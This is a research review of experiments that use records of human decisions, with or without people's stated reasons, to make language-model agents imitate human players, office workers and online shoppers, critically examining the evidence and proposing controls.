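When an agent is trained to copy human decisions, its accuracy on recorded steps should overstate how well it performs on its own, and by more on long tasks where mistakes are hard to undo. Corrections in situations the agent reached itself should therefore help more than the same number of additional clean demonstrations. If clean demonstrations help just as much, the more optimistic analysis by Foster and colleagues is the better guide.

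If traces leave out information that people used to make their decisions, more traces should bring an agent's overall mix of actions closer to people's, but its predictions of individual decisions should stop improving at a certain level. Recording what the person saw should raise that level. If a larger dataset alone raises it, the traces already contained the information.

Adding earlier actions to the prompt or the training data can improve next-action accuracy but reduce success when the agent runs alone, so an experiment has to measure both.

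Rationales should help most when several rules fit the recorded actions and the test includes cases where those rules lead to different actions. They should help little on new steps from familiar situations. The essential control is to give the agent reasons taken from other steps. If those work equally well, the benefit comes from the extra text or computation rather than from what the person said. Human reasons should beat synthesized ones mainly where the person relied on something that is missing from the record but that the agent can observe or find out when it acts.

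**Invention.** Agents trained on human rationales that mention facts the agents can't observe should start to assert such facts themselves. A researcher can test this by counting the claims in an agent's explanations that its observations don't support, before and after training on the rationales.

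## Laboratory experiments that show the model human choices

Laboratory games make it easy to test whether a trace changes an agent's behaviour, because the researcher knows the payoffs, has records of people who played under the same rules, and can run the same model with and without those records. If the two sets of runs differ by more than chance, something in the prompt caused the difference. Most of these experiments put the traces in the model's context window, and most used models from 2024 and 2025.

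### A seller's first thirty prices

Feng and colleagues took their records from earlier experiments in which people sold a fictitious product in 60 second-price auctions. Before each auction, the seller learns how many computerized buyers will take part (1, 4, 7 or 10) and sets a reserve price between 0 and 100. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is higher. If the top two bids are 60 and 30, a reserve price of 20 earns the seller 30, one of 40 earns 40, and one of 70 earns nothing because no bid reaches it.

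The researchers created 40 agents for each of their three models, with the age, gender, race and field of study of real sellers. These agents played round by round without seeing any human record. In the imitation conditions, a model received one person's first 30 rounds, including bids and profits, and filled in rounds 31 to 60 under one of three instructions. The table gives the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between each agent's prices and those of its paired person.

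| Condition | Instruction | Distance from the person |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | Maximize profit | about 0.62 |
| Direct imitation | Replicate the person's strategy as closely as possible | about 0.31 |
| Context-aware | Maximize profit, with the record as a reference | about 0.40 |
| Theory-guided | Maximize profit, using the record and auction theory | about 0.40 |

A distance of 0.31 is a closer match than it seems, because even a perfect imitator would score about 0.2. Two sets of 30 prices drawn at random from the same distribution differ by that much on average.

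The agents' choices still varied less than people's. Three quarters of the human sellers had an entropy above 2 bits, while agents that were not shown a trace rarely exceeded 1.2 bits. The instruction to imitate the trace directly roughly doubled the agents' entropy, and the other two instructions also raised it, but agents in every condition stayed well below the most variable people, who were above 4 bits.

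In the version of the paper published in November 2025, Feng and colleagues keep only direct imitation, test it only on GPT-4o, and report much better figures. The distance falls from 0.41 to 0.05, and entropy rises from 1.43 bits to 4.62, compared with 5.08 for people. The figures probably improved because this version compares all the agents' prices with all the people's prices, whereas the earlier one compared each agent with one person. Pooling can hide individual errors. Forty agents that each stuck to a different price would have an entropy of 5.3 bits as a group and zero individually. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes a similar difference between group and individual behaviour in repeated cooperation games on networks.

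GPT-4o did just as well when the researchers hid the round numbers, reversed the rounds or shuffled them, with distances of 0.04 to 0.05 throughout. Feng and colleagues infer that the model picks up underlying patterns rather than the surface order of the data. But if order makes no difference, the model makes little use of how the seller's pricing developed. In one plotted example, it misses a seller's sudden change of strategy. A program that picked at random from the seller's earlier prices for the same number of buyers might score about as well, but the researchers did not test one.

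The other task, the newsvendor problem, gave a similar result. The player orders q newspapers at c each before knowing the demand D, then sells them at p each. The profit is p × min(q, D) − c × q. The best order is the quantity that demand stays below with probability (p − c)/p. With a price of 10, a cost of 4, and demand equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, that probability is 0.6 and the best order is 180. GPT-4o's orders varied much less than people's, with a standard deviation of 21 compared with 61. When the model was given a person's first 15 rounds, the standard deviation of its orders for the other 15 rose to 44, and its distance from people fell from 0.30 to 0.11.

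Describing a temperament to the model worked far worse than showing it a record of human choices. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be a risk-seeking seller, it set an average reserve price of 82 and sold only 8% of its items, and its distance from people was 0.84. Telling it to be risk-averse left the distance almost unchanged, at 0.42.

### Following people when told to make money

The agents told to maximize profit still moved towards the human record, about 70% as far as the direct imitators did. Feng and colleagues conclude that human data can override both a model's default behaviour and the guidance of optimal theory, though their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. If they are right, anyone who puts human traces in a prompt to improve an agent's performance may get human mistakes as well.

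The theory-guided prompt contained very little theory. It told the agent that an optimal reserve price exists and does not depend on the number of buyers, but it did not give the price. An agent could work it out. With one buyer and the low valuations described in the sellers' instructions, which average 25, a reserve price r earns on average

r × (1 − (r/100)^(1/3)),

which is highest when r is about 42. Without a trace, GPT-4o set a price of about 2 when it faced a single buyer. That earns about 1.5 per auction, compared with 10.5 at the best price.

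So GPT-4o's default play was far from optimal, although Feng and colleagues describe the models' defaults as rational and profit-maximizing. Its average price was 16 and people's was 27, so an agent that raised its prices towards the human level would often have moved closer to the optimum too. Agents told to maximize profit may have followed the human record because it helped them increase their profit.

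The newsvendor results fit this explanation. The models' default orders were already close to the best quantity, so human records offered little help to an agent instructed to seek profit. Agents with that instruction ordered less like people than the direct imitators did, and their orders were steadier and less biased.

Another weakness of the comparison is that agents with a trace wrote all their remaining prices in a single answer, whereas agents without one played one round at a time and saw each result. The experiment therefore shows that the record, instruction and format together changed the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the person's choices. Researchers could isolate that effect by keeping the bids and format the same and replacing the person's prices with those of another person or a computer program.

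### Examples that models copy

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) changed only the human examples in the prompt. They used the 11–20 money request game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 shekels. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. A player's request therefore suggests how many steps ahead they have reasoned. The typical human choice was 17, or three steps.

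Gao and colleagues ran eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, a thousand times each in early 2024. None matched the 108 people in the original experiment. GPT-4 asked for 19 every time, which put its Jensen–Shannon divergence from people at 0.50. (These figures use natural logarithms, so the maximum is 0.69 instead of 1.)

They then added one of two sets of three example answers to the prompt, with a reason for each answer. The first set was 20, 19 and 18, and each reason went one step further than the last. The second set was 11, 12 and 13. The models' answers generally clustered around whichever set the prompt included, and Gao and colleagues write that the models "appear to merely copy the examples".

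The models may have been continuing a pattern in the examples rather than copying them. After seeing 11, 12 and 13, GPT-3.5 gave an average answer of 14.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00. Claude 3 Opus averaged 13.87 with those examples and 17.13 with 18 to 20. Both 14 and 17 are one step beyond the examples and appear in neither set. GPT-4 was an exception, averaging only 12.52 after seeing the high numbers, perhaps because it carried the chain of reasoning well past the examples. In either case, swapping the examples changed the answers while the rules stayed the same, so this is cleaner evidence of a causal effect than the auction experiment.

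Giving a model the original research paper to consult helped more. With this retrieval, GPT-4's divergence from people fell from 0.50 to 0.13 and GPT-3.5's from 0.42 to 0.20, though both still differed significantly from people. The paper reports how people chose, so the models had access to the human distribution. But a model produces only one number per session, without access to its answers in other sessions. To match the human distribution, it would have to vary its answers across sessions in the right proportions, which is harder than finding those proportions in the paper.

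Fine-tuning brought the models' choices closest to people's. Gao and colleagues trained the models on 108 choices, each with a reason, in the same proportions as the original human choices. The fine-tuned GPT-4o had a divergence of 0.015, and its answers could not be distinguished from people's in a permutation test. This test repeatedly reassigns the labels "person" and "model" at random, and about a third of the reassignments produced a gap at least as large as the real one (p = 0.34). GPT-3.5 reached 0.030 after fine-tuning, and its answers remained distinguishable from people's (p = 0.012).

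The researchers reconstructed the reasons from descriptions in the 2012 paper, which weakens this result as evidence for human rationales. For example, they often gave guessing as the reason for the numbers from 11 to 16. They also didn't fine-tune a model on the choices alone, so nobody can tell whether the reasons helped. They measured the match against the same human distribution that the training data reproduced. The match was not stable either. When the team repeated the experiment in October 2024, the average answer rose from 17.42 to 17.90. The distance between the two runs' distributions was 0.06, four times the distance between the model's and people's distributions in the main test.

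Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on data from many psychology experiments, scored 0.20 on this game and was clearly distinguishable from people. It was still closer to people than any of the eight general models given only the rules, which scored between 0.39 and 0.56. Some of its explanations misstated the rules, for instance by including a bonus for choosing 20 when the opponent chose 19. Gao and colleagues did not test Centaur's base model, so it is unclear how much the fine-tuning helped.

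### Cue or lesson

Gao and colleagues compare the effect of examples to a demand effect, in which participants in an experiment work out what the researcher wants and supply it. On this reading, the examples cue the models to give the kind of answer the user expects, but don't teach them how people reason.

The results from the prompts with three examples support part of this reading. People rarely choose 11, 12 or 13, so a model predicting human choices could have discounted these examples. But the results would look the same if the model had inferred from the three answers that this group of players picks low numbers, which is reasonable when the prompt contains no other evidence about them. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The cue reading is also a weaker objection to the auction study, where the direct imitators were explicitly instructed to copy.

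Changing the game's payoffs could show whether a model has learned how people reason about the game or only which numbers to produce. Its answers should shift as people's do if it has learned the reasoning, and stay the same if it has learned only the numbers. Gao and colleagues had suitable variants and human data for them. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also earns the bonus if the other asks for 11, and people then choose 19 more often. They tested the variants on models given no examples but did not report results for the fine-tuned GPT-4o, and they acknowledge that its match with people is no evidence of how it would behave in new situations.

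Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, ran a test of this kind with GPT-4o. They wrote prompts describing players with different depths of strategic reasoning, then used fewer than 200 human choices from the original game to find the mixture of these players that best matched people. For comparison, they fitted mixtures of prompts with no theoretical basis, such as historical figures, personality types, and plain instructions to pick certain numbers. Some of these matched people in one version of the game but failed in others. The mixture based on reasoning depth carried over to four new games, where it cut prediction error by 53 to 73% compared with GPT-4o without such prompts.

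They then generated 883,320 new games by varying the payoffs and other rules, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people each play one. In the average game, the same mixture assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as plain GPT-4o did.

The results show that a close match in one game isn't enough to tell whether a model has learned anything beyond that game, because telling the model to pick particular numbers can produce the same match. The experiments didn't test whether examples in a prompt would transfer equally well, because these agents received no human traces. The human choices only determined how many players of each type to simulate, and the descriptions came from economic theory.

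### More human history in a grid world

Even if a few examples act mainly as cues, a model might learn something about the person from a longer record. In *Predicting and Understanding Human Action Decisions* (Nguyen, Jamale and Gonzalez, 2024), about 400 people searched a 10-by-10 grid for the most valuable of four targets, with a small penalty for each step. Each person played the same grid 40 times. After each round, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 70B received all of that person's routes so far, with the targets reached and their values, and predicted the next route.

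The researchers compared these predictions with an instance-based learning model, a psychological theory of decisions from experience written as a program. It stores each past situation, action and outcome as a memory, and estimates an action's value as

V = Σ pᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is a past outcome and pᵢ is the probability of recalling it. Recent and frequent experiences are easier to recall. Suppose an action led to 0.2 points one step ago and 0.9 points 16 steps ago. With the study's settings and no random noise, the recall probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, so the action's estimated value is 0.39, below the plain average of 0.55. A player who remembers like this can give up on a good but distant target after a recent disappointment.

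The table gives the share of rounds in which each model predicted the right target. In the harder grids, a less valuable target lay much closer to the start than the best one did.

| What people saw | Grid | Instance-based model | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | Easier | 68.8% | 65.8% | 65.1% |
| Whole grid | Harder | 56.0% | 59.4% | 52.3% |
| One cell at a time | Easier | 60.8% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
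| One cell at a time | Harder | 38.2% | 60.2% | 54.2% |

The instance-based model was the most accurate during the first 10 rounds. The language models improved quickly as the record grew, then matched or overtook the instance-based model. So a theory of how people learn was more useful than the language models' general knowledge only when the record was short.

The players gained experience as the record grew longer, so this design can't show whether the additional history caused the improvement. By round 30, many players had probably settled on one target and were repeating the same route, which is easy to predict from the last round alone. Showing the model only the last two or three rounds at every stage would separate the effect of a longer record from that of the players' experience. The instance-based model was also at a disadvantage because, unlike the language models, it received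 no description of the task, and the researchers used its default settings without fitting them to people. Both language models are now old, and the study provides little evidence about how current ones would compare.

### Six ways to use an office worker's days

A trace of a working day is less repetitive than a series of auctions or rounds on one grid. For *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) filmed a shared office for 43 hours and recorded what people were doing, using six labels such as working at a computer, talking and having a meal. They then used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B to simulate the five people with the longest records.

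Each simulated worker planned a day, remembered earlier events and repeatedly chose what to do next. The researchers varied the information behind those choices in six ways. In the table, divergence measures how much an agent's time on each activity differed from the real person's. Variation measures how much one person's days differed from each other. Real days averaged 26.7 changes of activity and had a variation of 0.097.

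| Information about the person | Divergence in time use | Changes of activity, compared with real days | Variation between days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and pronouns only | 0.21 | −13.0 | 0.058 |
| Description the person wrote | 0.24 | −10.8 | 0.043 |
| Description with habits inferred from traces | 0.19 | −15.0 | 0.064 |
| Description with two real days as examples | 0.22 | −13.4 | 0.044 |
| Description, with statistics from traces choosing each activity | 0.010 | +38.0 | 0.018 |
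| Inferred habits and statistics combined | 0.010 | +32.3 | 0.026 |

Showing the model two of a person's real days did not produce a better simulation than giving it only a name and pronouns, even though the scoring data included those days. GPT-5.4-mini, the newest model, had a divergence of 0.24 with the two days and 0.23 without them.

The traces did contain useful information. In the last two conditions, the researchers calculated how often each activity followed another and how common it was at each time of day, then used those frequencies to choose or help choose the next activity. Simulated time use then matched real time use almost exactly. But the simulated people changed activity more than twice as often as the real ones and their days were too alike, errors that a measure of time use alone would miss.

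In a smaller test with GPT-5.4-mini, Cheng and colleagues left out one day at a time and compared the simulation with that day. The divergence in time use was 0.29 with example days, 0.30 with only a name and pronouns, and 0.071 with statistics. Averaging the person's other days, without a language model, gave 0.065. A similar baseline would be useful for the auction study.

Examples helped a lot in the auction and little in the office, perhaps because the tasks differed. The auction agents only had to continue a list of numbers, and the record was already in the form of the answer. In the office simulation, the example days were one part of a longer description, and the agent also had to weigh a plan it had written for itself, its surroundings and its colleagues' interruptions. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the office study, with only five people, can't support general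 claims about simulated workers.

### From one game to another

No one appears to have repeated Feng's or Gao's experiments with 2026 models. The closest newer work is *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026). It tests transfer directly, but converts the traces into short profiles before using them.

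One language model reads a participant's choices, along with any messages and survey answers, and scores the participant from 0 to 10 on traits taken from the research literature. It must cite evidence in the record for each score. A second model then plays the game using these profiles. The researchers select the traits that best reproduce human results in one set of experiments, then test them on new people playing under different rules. They did this for three-way bargaining, variants of the 11–20 game, and public-goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund.

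In all three families of games, profiles with a single well-chosen trait predicted the distribution of human results better than no profile or a general-purpose persona. Adding every available trait did not clearly improve the predictions further, and some traits made them worse than having no profile. A human record can therefore help under new rules, at least after someone has identified which part of it matters. Different people took part in the experiments used for selection and for testing, so the test concerns groups and does not show that a record of one person's choices predicts what that person will do in a new game.

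Transfer between families was much less reliable. When Na and colleagues used profiles from one family to simulate another, the gains were uneven, and some predictions were worse than with no profile. Profiles from one family could improve predictions for a second even when profiles from the second worsened predictions for the first. A researcher who wants to use old records to simulate a new kind of task therefore needs some human data from the new task, at least to check that the old records don't make the simulation worse.

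## Online shopping records with and without the shoppers' reasons

A player in the 11–20 game has ten possible moves, but a shopper can click any of the many links and buttons on a page or type anything into the search box, so an agent has far more ways to get the next action wrong. Shopping records are still useful for studying reasons because several teams have compared agents that had reasons for the recorded clicks with agents that had only the clicks.

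### Clicks with reasons written afterwards

Lu and colleagues reduced the actions in their Amazon sessions to clicking, submitting text and closing the window. At each step after the first, a model received the pages so far, the shopper's real earlier actions and a synthesized rationale for each of them. It then generated a rationale for the next action, followed by the action.

The best prompted model in these 2025 tests, DeepSeek-R1, exactly matched the shopper's action 11.86% of the time. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 11.69%, and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 9.34%. Shoppers searched an average of 2.82 times per session, over seven times as often as they used a filter, whereas the prompted models tended to keep their first search terms and filter the results.

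Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, to 17.26%. Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the pages and actions alone to measure how much the rationales contributed.

| Fine-tuned model | Exact match, no rationales | Exact match, with rationales | Purchase F1, no rationales | Purchase F1, with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.67% | 17.26% | 26.92% | 33.86% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.17% | 15.84% | 17.99% | 30.12% |
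| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.31% | 15.77% | 4.73% | 33.99% |

Nearly all of Qwen's improvement in exact match came from the recorded actions. It scored 4.25% before fine-tuning. Training on actions added about 12.4 points, and including the rationales added another 0.6. Llama gained 6.5 points from the rationales, but it had improved much less from the actions alone. Lu and colleagues report significance tests comparing fine-tuned models with prompted ones, but none comparing training with and without rationales.

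The evidence is stronger for the last step of a session, where the model predicts whether the shopper buys or leaves. About 14% of the sessions ended in a purchase. If the test sessions had the same mix, a model that predicted a purchase every time would have a precision of 14%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 24%. DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of 20.01%, below that level, and Qwen without rationales scored just above it. All three models trained with rationales scored at least 30%.

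It is less clear why the rationales helped. Removing them took away both the explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model than any of the three, and the text that the trained model wrote before acting. Training on rationales taken from other steps could separate these effects, but Lu and colleagues did not run that control.

### Asking the shoppers

Wang and colleagues collected reasons from the shoppers themselves for the OPeRA dataset. They asked 84 Amazon customers to shop as usual for four weeks with a browser plug-in that saved clicks, scrolls, typed text, the code of each page and a screenshot. The plug-in also showed random pop-ups with a question that depended on what the shopper had just done. For example, shoppers might see "Why did you decide to add this product to your cart?" after adding an item, or a question about what they were looking for after scrolling.

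Participants earned 5 dollars for each week in which they completed a purchase session and left at least two recorded reasons, plus a bonus of 10 dollars for four such weeks in a row. These payments gave them an incentive to type something into the pop-up, whether or not they knew why they had clicked. (A later section deals with how far such self-reports can be trusted.)

Fifty-one people contributed 692 sessions with 28,904 actions and 604 reasons. The team removed scrolls, which made up two thirds of the actions, and other actions it considered uninformative. This left 527 sessions with 5,856 actions and 207 reasons, or about one reason for every 28 actions. At least 320 of the remaining sessions contain no reason.

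OPeRA's sample is also narrow. *Customer-Agent* (2026) criticizes OPeRA for its short sessions and because most of its shoppers were students and researchers with similar incomes and shopping habits.

About 60% of the filtered sessions end in a purchase, compared with 14% in the data of Lu and colleagues. One cause is that the team recruited people who planned to buy something. Another is that it split the clicks into sessions partly at buttons such as "buy now" and "add to cart", and counted clicks on those buttons as purchases. Scores for predicting how a session ends are therefore not comparable between the two datasets.

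### What the reasons added to a prompt

OPeRA also contains a persona for each shopper, based on a survey about personality, background and shopping habits and, for some shoppers, an interview. Wang and colleagues tested four models on 902 actions from 90 sessions by 15 shoppers. Each model received one of three prompts: the full information, everything except the persona, or the actions and pages without the persona or reasons.

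The paper labels the last of these prompts "w/o rationale", which is easy to misread because the prompt also lacks the persona. Comparing it with the full prompt mixes the effect of the reasons with the effect of the persona. To isolate the effect of the reasons, this table compares it with the prompt that lacks only the persona.

| Model, no persona in the prompt | Exact match, with reasons | Exact match, no reasons | Session outcome F1, with reasons | Session outcome F1, no reasons |
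|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22.06% | 21.28% | 58.47% | 51.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.52% | 15.74% | 48.86% | 47.92% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.75% | 10.08% | 43.10% | 43.10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.31% | 8.76% | 33.21% | 34.19% |

With the shoppers' reasons in the prompt, GPT-4.1 got seven more of the 902 actions right and Claude six more, while DeepSeek-R1 got two fewer and Llama four fewer. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

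Wang and colleagues write that removing the reasons made most models worse on most measures, particularly at predicting how sessions ended. But only GPT-4.1 lost more than one point on session outcomes. Across the four models and four measures in their main comparison, removing the reasons lowered ten scores, raised five and left one unchanged. The two largest drops were both for GPT-4.1, in session outcomes and in macro F1 over action types, which fell from 45.55% to 34.93%. The test included only 40 exits, so a few predictions can change macro F1 substantially.

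These results don't show that human reasons are useless either. The test sessions contained about 35 reasons, if reasons were as common there as in the rest of the data. A reason might help a lot with the next step or two and still barely change an average over 902 steps, most of which came long after any reason or in sessions without one. A better analysis would score only the steps that follow a reason.

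Chen, Lu and colleagues reran the prediction test in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, varying only the shopper's profile. Without a profile, the model predicted 19.09% of actions exactly, no better than GPT-4.1 did in 2025. A profile built from what the shoppers said about themselves, including their shopping rationales, lowered accuracy to 17.06%. A profile the model inferred from their clicks raised it to 25.69%.

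Chen, Lu and colleagues point out that the inferred profiles describe particular shopping episodes, which suits them to predicting particular actions. They also describe held-out sessions for their test on product categories but not for this one, so the inferred profiles may contain information from the sessions that the model had to predict. The result therefore doesn't show that the model understood the shoppers better than they understood themselves.

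### Rewards for matching the shopper

Zhang and colleagues argue in Shop-R1 that when a model is fine-tuned on synthesized rationales, the quality of its explanations is limited by the model that wrote the rationales. They therefore fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on such rationales only to start training, then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reasons and earns rewards mainly for its actions.

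A correct exit earns 0.8 points, including 0.5 for a readable format. Clicks and text entries can earn far more through the bonus for matching text, which is 1,000 times the ROUGE-L similarity score. This score is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Suppose the shopper typed "wireless earbuds" and the model typed "wireless running earbuds". Both of the shopper's words appear in order, so recall is 1, and two of the model's three words match, so precision is 0.67. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.8, so the bonus is 800 points. Similarity below a threshold, for instance 0.75, earns no bonus.

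The multiplier makes the right words outweigh partial credit within a single step. It doesn't make a step where the shopper typed a search count a thousand times as much as one where the shopper left, because the training algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of answers to the same situation.

Shop-R1 raised exact match from 16.76% after fine-tuning to 27.72%, though most of the gain came from one kind of action. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward left exact match at 16.55%.

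| Shopper's action | Exact match after fine-tuning | Exact match after Shop-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 4.93% | 7.39% |
| Text entry | 3.84% | 7.53% |
| Exit | 49.80% | 81.84% |

Based on the overall scores, exits made up about 27% of the test and account for roughly four fifths of the improvement. The model became much better at recognizing when shoppers leave, but only slightly better at predicting what they click or type.

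The small reward for confident explanations made little difference. Without it, exact match was 26.93%, and F1 over action types was higher, at 33.74% against 31.28% with it. Removing the earlier pages from the history lowered exact match far more, to 14.74%. This fits the theoretical prediction that an imitator needs to see what the person saw.

### Reinforcement learning that forgot how people leave

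In Customer-R1, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the OPeRA dataset, with each shopper's persona in the prompt. Fine-tuning required a reason for every action, but people had given only 207 reasons for 5,856 actions, so the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the rest, more than 96% of the total. The next table gives the results on 902 test actions.

| Training | Exact match | Session outcome F1 |
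|---|---|---|
| None | 7.32% | 41.11% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 24.72% | 40.51% |
| Fine-tuning only | 35.14% | 66.29% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 39.58% | 79.45% |

Reinforcement learning alone more than tripled exact match, but the resulting model behaved very little like a shopper. It predicted 831 clicks, four text entries, no exits and 67 outputs that fit none of these types. The real shoppers made 786 clicks, 76 text entries and 40 exits. Many of the predicted clicks were on purchase, review and search buttons, which are common and easy to find on the page.

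Reinforcement learning can only reward actions that a model tries. An untrained model that almost never closes the window has almost no chance to learn when people do so. Meanwhile, each time it happens to guess a common button correctly, it becomes more likely to guess that button again. Fine-tuning on the human traces first made the rarer actions likely enough to be tried and rewarded, which preserved the variety of the agent's actions as well as raising its accuracy.

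Every shopping test described so far gives the model the shopper's real history at each step, so none shows how a simulated shopper behaves on its own.

### Did the reasons help Customer-R1?

Wang and colleagues also trained and tested the model without the persona and without reasons. They describe the second change as "further removing rationale from both input and generation". "Further" suggests that the persona was already gone, as in the prompt experiment on OPeRA, but they don't say so explicitly.

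| Condition | Exact match, fine-tuned | Exact match, with reinforcement learning added | Macro F1, fine-tuned | Macro F1, with reinforcement learning added | Outcome F1, fine-tuned | Outcome F1, with reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona and reasons | 35.14% | 39.58% | 75.28% | 78.50% | 75.85% | 79.45% |
| Reasons, no persona | 35.37% | 37.80% | 64.22% | 66.67% | 60.95% | 59.73% |
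| No reasons, and probably no persona | 32.04% | 34.15% | 67.93% | 73.15% | 71.38% | 67.37% |

Exact match is about three to five points lower without reasons than in any of the other rows. This difference doesn't depend on what happened to the persona.

The results on the other measures depend on whether the last row still includes the persona. If it does, removing the reasons made every measure worse, as Wang and colleagues conclude. If it doesn't, the right comparison is with the middle row, and removing the reasons improved macro F1 by 3.7 points after fine-tuning and 6.5 points after reinforcement learning, and session-outcome prediction by 10.4 and 7.6 points respectively. On this second, more natural reading, reasons helped the model find the right button but made it worse at judging whether a shopper would buy or leave.

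The outcome scores are too unstable to support a strong conclusion either way. They are based on 90 sessions, and for the same fine-tuned model Wang and colleagues report 66.29% in their main results and 75.85% in this comparison. That gap is almost as large as the biggest effect in the previous paragraph.

Training on reasons accounts for only part of the improvement in exact match. The model that had no training scored 10.20% with reasons and 4.10% without them (the first figure is again for the prompt without a persona). It had learned nothing from the dataset's rationales, so reading earlier reasons or writing one before acting must have helped by itself.

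Lu and colleagues report that their finding also holds on OPeRA, where rationales raised exact match from 32.04% to 35.14%. Those figures and the accompanying outcome scores of 71.38% and 75.85% are identical to Customer-R1's. They appear to come from the same experiment, so they aren't a second confirmation, and the comparison may include the effect of the persona.

### The right average and the wrong customers

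For some purposes, a simulator only has to match shoppers' average behaviour. In an A/B test, for example, a shop shows two versions of a page to different visitors and compares what they do. *SimGym* (2026) replaces the visitors with agents whose personas come from each shop's own traffic. Across 20 online shops, these agents reached an alignment score of 69% and a correlation of 0.64 with real behaviour. When the personas came from similar shops instead, the correlation was 0.27.

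A simulator can match an average and still be wrong about individuals, like the clone that approved half of the refund requests at random.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, measured errors of this kind where real money was at stake. The data are from a Chinese matchmaking service, not a web shop, and cover 2,790 chats between a language-model sales agent and parents looking for a partner for their adult child. In 793 of them, the parent later paid. Chen stopped 374 chats at up to three points each and had a simulator based on Claude write the parent's next message, given the conversation so far and the parent's profile.

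Another language model rated each real message and its simulated counterpart from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Simulated messages averaged 0.09 points higher than real ones for parents who eventually paid, and 0.40 points higher for parents who never paid. Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, while the share that seemed to be considering a purchase rose from 21.9% to 40.1%. In one case, the simulated parent asked "How much?" where the real parent had answered "Busy".

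Telling the simulator that it may be bored, impatient or uninterested reduced its average error from +0.24 to −0.04, so anyone checking only average behaviour would have seen almost nothing wrong. But the simulator now made future buyers too reluctant (−0.19) and still made non-buyers slightly too keen (+0.10). The gap between the two groups' errors was 0.29, compared with 0.30 before the instruction was added. A simulator based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without the instruction, had a gap of 0.33.

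Chen attributes the gap to training that rewards models for being helpful and engaged, and argues that the simulator lacks a way of behaving rather than information. That may explain why simulated customers were too keen on average, but an ideal simulator would probably also show a gap, because the parents, like the refund clerk, knew things that the record left out. If nothing earlier in the chat distinguishes future buyers from non-buyers, even the most accurate simulator has to treat both groups alike. It then looks too keen for the non-buyers and too reluctant for the buyers, as the instructed simulator did. Estimating how much of the gap a better model could remove would first require knowing how well the chat so far predicts payment.

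After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real parents seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. Whatever the cause of this gap, a sales agent that practised on the simulated parents would learn to pitch more often than real customers' interest justifies.

### Human reasons and synthesized ones

The improvements from fine-tuning are evidence for synthesized rationales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the reasons in Lu's training data and nearly all of those in Customer-R1. Hou and colleagues found further support in 2026 when they compared fine-tuned simulators on OPeRA and on logs from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Adding rationales to the training brought simulated shoppers closer to the individuals they imitated, lowering a divergence score from 26.48 to 24.31 on OPeRA and from 29.82 to 25.16 on Taobao, though one of the four measures got worse on OPeRA. Ordinary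 shopping logs don't record reasons, so the Taobao result presumably also depends on model-written explanations.

The prompt experiment on OPeRA is the only direct evidence here on the effect of shoppers' own reasons, and it found small effects in both directions. None of these studies compared a model trained on shoppers' stated reasons with one trained on reasons a language model wrote for the same clicks. It is therefore untested whether shoppers' own reasons make better training data, or whether synthesized reasons are an adequate substitute.

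As a control in Customer-R1, Wang and colleagues gave the model another shopper's persona. Exact match fell from 39.58% with the shopper's own persona to 28.94%, below the 37.80% it reached with no persona. So the model was using the persona's content, although it may have used it partly to identify the shopper if other sessions by the same shoppers were in the training data. A similar control would be useful for reasons, but none of these studies swapped them between shoppers.

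A direct test would take each step for which a shopper gave a reason and create four versions of it: one with the shopper's reason, one with a synthesized reason of the same length, one with a reason from an unrelated step, and one with no reason. It should score the model on the steps that follow and report separate results for reasons that mention something missing from the page, because human reasons should have their main advantage there if the theory is right. OPeRA's 207 reasons, split this way, would probably be too few to detect anything but a large difference.

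## Models trained on psychology experiments and their performance on new tasks

The shopping models were trained and tested on the same kind of activity. A model meant to stand in for people generally must also predict what they do in situations missing from its training data. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) pursued this goal with Centaur, a language model trained to predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

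### How Centaur was made

The training data, called Psych-101, come from 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Binz and colleagues rewrote each person's session as text. In one sample, a player chooses between slot machines B and C, presses C and loses 8 points, presses B and gets nothing, then presses B again and gets 1 point. A record contains the instructions, what the person saw and chose, and any feedback. It doesn't contain the person's reasons, so Centaur shows what an agent can learn from traces without rationales.

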